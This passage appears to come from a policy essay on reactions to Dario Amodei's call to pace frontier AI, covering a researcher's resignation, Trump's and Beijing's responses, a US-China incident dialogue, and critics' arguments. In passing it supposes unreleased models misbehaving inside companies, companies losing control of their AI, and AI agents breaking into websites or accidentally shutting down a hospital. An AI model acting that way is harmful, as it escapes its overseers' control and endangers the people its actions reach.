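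Their reasons also differed. Rotblat's original reason for the work had disappeared, while Coxon thought the work itself was becoming too dangerous, whoever the rival was. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*). He also warned against using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster, and suggested that even a temporary ban on improving models might be needed.

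Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors but was worried about what the pressure would do later. He left after only four months, two months before he would have received any shares, so he gave up a good deal and kept no stake in Anthropic's value. This makes him a more disinterested witness than the executives. But he had never urged a government to race China, so his resignation is not evidence of whether the people who did now regret it.

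There is also little evidence that Coxon prompted Amodei to write his essay. Amodei gave self-improving AI and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons, and the essay probably took more than four days to prepare. But Coxon's posts did help make many more people ready to read it.

### How Washington and Beijing answered

Trump rejected the idea two days after the essay appeared. He called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). His chip policy fit that view less well than Amodei's did. NDTV notes that Trump kept controls on the most advanced chips but was willing to sell China Nvidia's H200, and that his administration had held back from harsher anti-smuggling measures. The government was also trying not to provoke China into restricting its exports of rare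 earths, which American weapons makers need.

Trump did accept part of the plan. In late September he and several AI companies agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, Amodei later wrote, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord let Trump support outside checks on AI companies without agreeing that they should slow down.

China's foreign ministry also criticised Amodei. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. An editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. (The newsletter writer Alberto mistakenly attributes that phrase to Xi in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.) That weekend, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their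 advantage in AI to hold back other countries' innovation.

The Global Times also interviewed Chinese experts, whom Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies had strong reasons to exaggerate AI's power and danger. Both speak with state approval, but Karpf and other American critics made similar points.

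### The US–China dialogue

Less than two weeks after Trump attacked the slowdown, his government agreed to talk to China about AI risks. Xi visited Washington in late September, and on the 25th the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The American title therefore doesn't show that the two governments agreed to discuss AI far beyond human ability.

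The governments still had to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that each country would first need a system requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to tell each other. He thought a likely case was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would be valuable even if neither slowed down.

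The two sides planned another round of talks for November. In a speech that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries were still establishing the channel. At the end of November, Amodei praised the White House for its steps towards an incident hotline, citing the September announcement.

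By December 2026, the two governments had a forum and an unfinished hotline, but neither had publicly promised to limit the pace of its AI development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He thought cooperation was harder because China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up.

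### Is pacing a gift to China?

Trump's objection assumes that Chinese companies would keep the same pace while American ones slowed. ChinaTalk disputes this because Chinese companies depend heavily on following American ones. Suppose learning from American models speeds up their progress by six months. If American companies delay each new model by six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap stays roughly the same.

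Limits on computing power would reduce the lead more, but perhaps not eliminate it. Each further step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computers falls behind by proportionally less. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

The argument is strongest for delaying releases, but such delays do the least to address Amodei's worries. A company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the model can still misbehave inside the company. Amodei's proposed waiting period directly addresses the use of unreleased models to build new ones. It does less to slow the companies' other research, which is why Lifland expects it to gain only a couple of months.

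Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks that Amodei overstates the danger of China pushing the frontier forward during an American pause. Much of their disagreement with Amodei depends on how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe, and nobody has a well-tested answer.

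### Does the warning about China defeat the plan?

Other critics think the way Amodei talks about China has made cooperation less likely. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci wrote that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a grave danger. He also cited a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat. He accepted that the export controls might be sound, but wanted Amodei to stress what both countries stood to lose.

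China agreed to talks within two weeks of the essay, so Amodei's language did not prevent them. But those talks require very little of China. Under Amodei's full plan, Chinese leaders would have to accept limits on their AI while the United States tried to keep them as far behind as possible. They might agree if they feared losing control of AI more than they feared American dominance, but he has given them reasons to fear both. The Franck Report warned of a similar problem in 1945, arguing that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries distrust an American proposal to control the bomb.

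In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts the warning itself. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. That question applies to Amodei, whose own reason for slowing down is that companies may lose control of what they build.

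Some American critics object mainly to Amodei's position in the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and he opposes letting the industry police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect large companies from new competitors, and adds that Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much to lose may be reluctant to criticise, so the objection is strongest against the voluntary part of the plan. In November Amodei himself asked for a law and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

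Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, described the same pressures from the Chinese side in a blog post published the day after Amodei's essay. In the post, which *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates, he wrote that if he slowed his own work, other companies would develop their models anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI cheaply and openly, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it.
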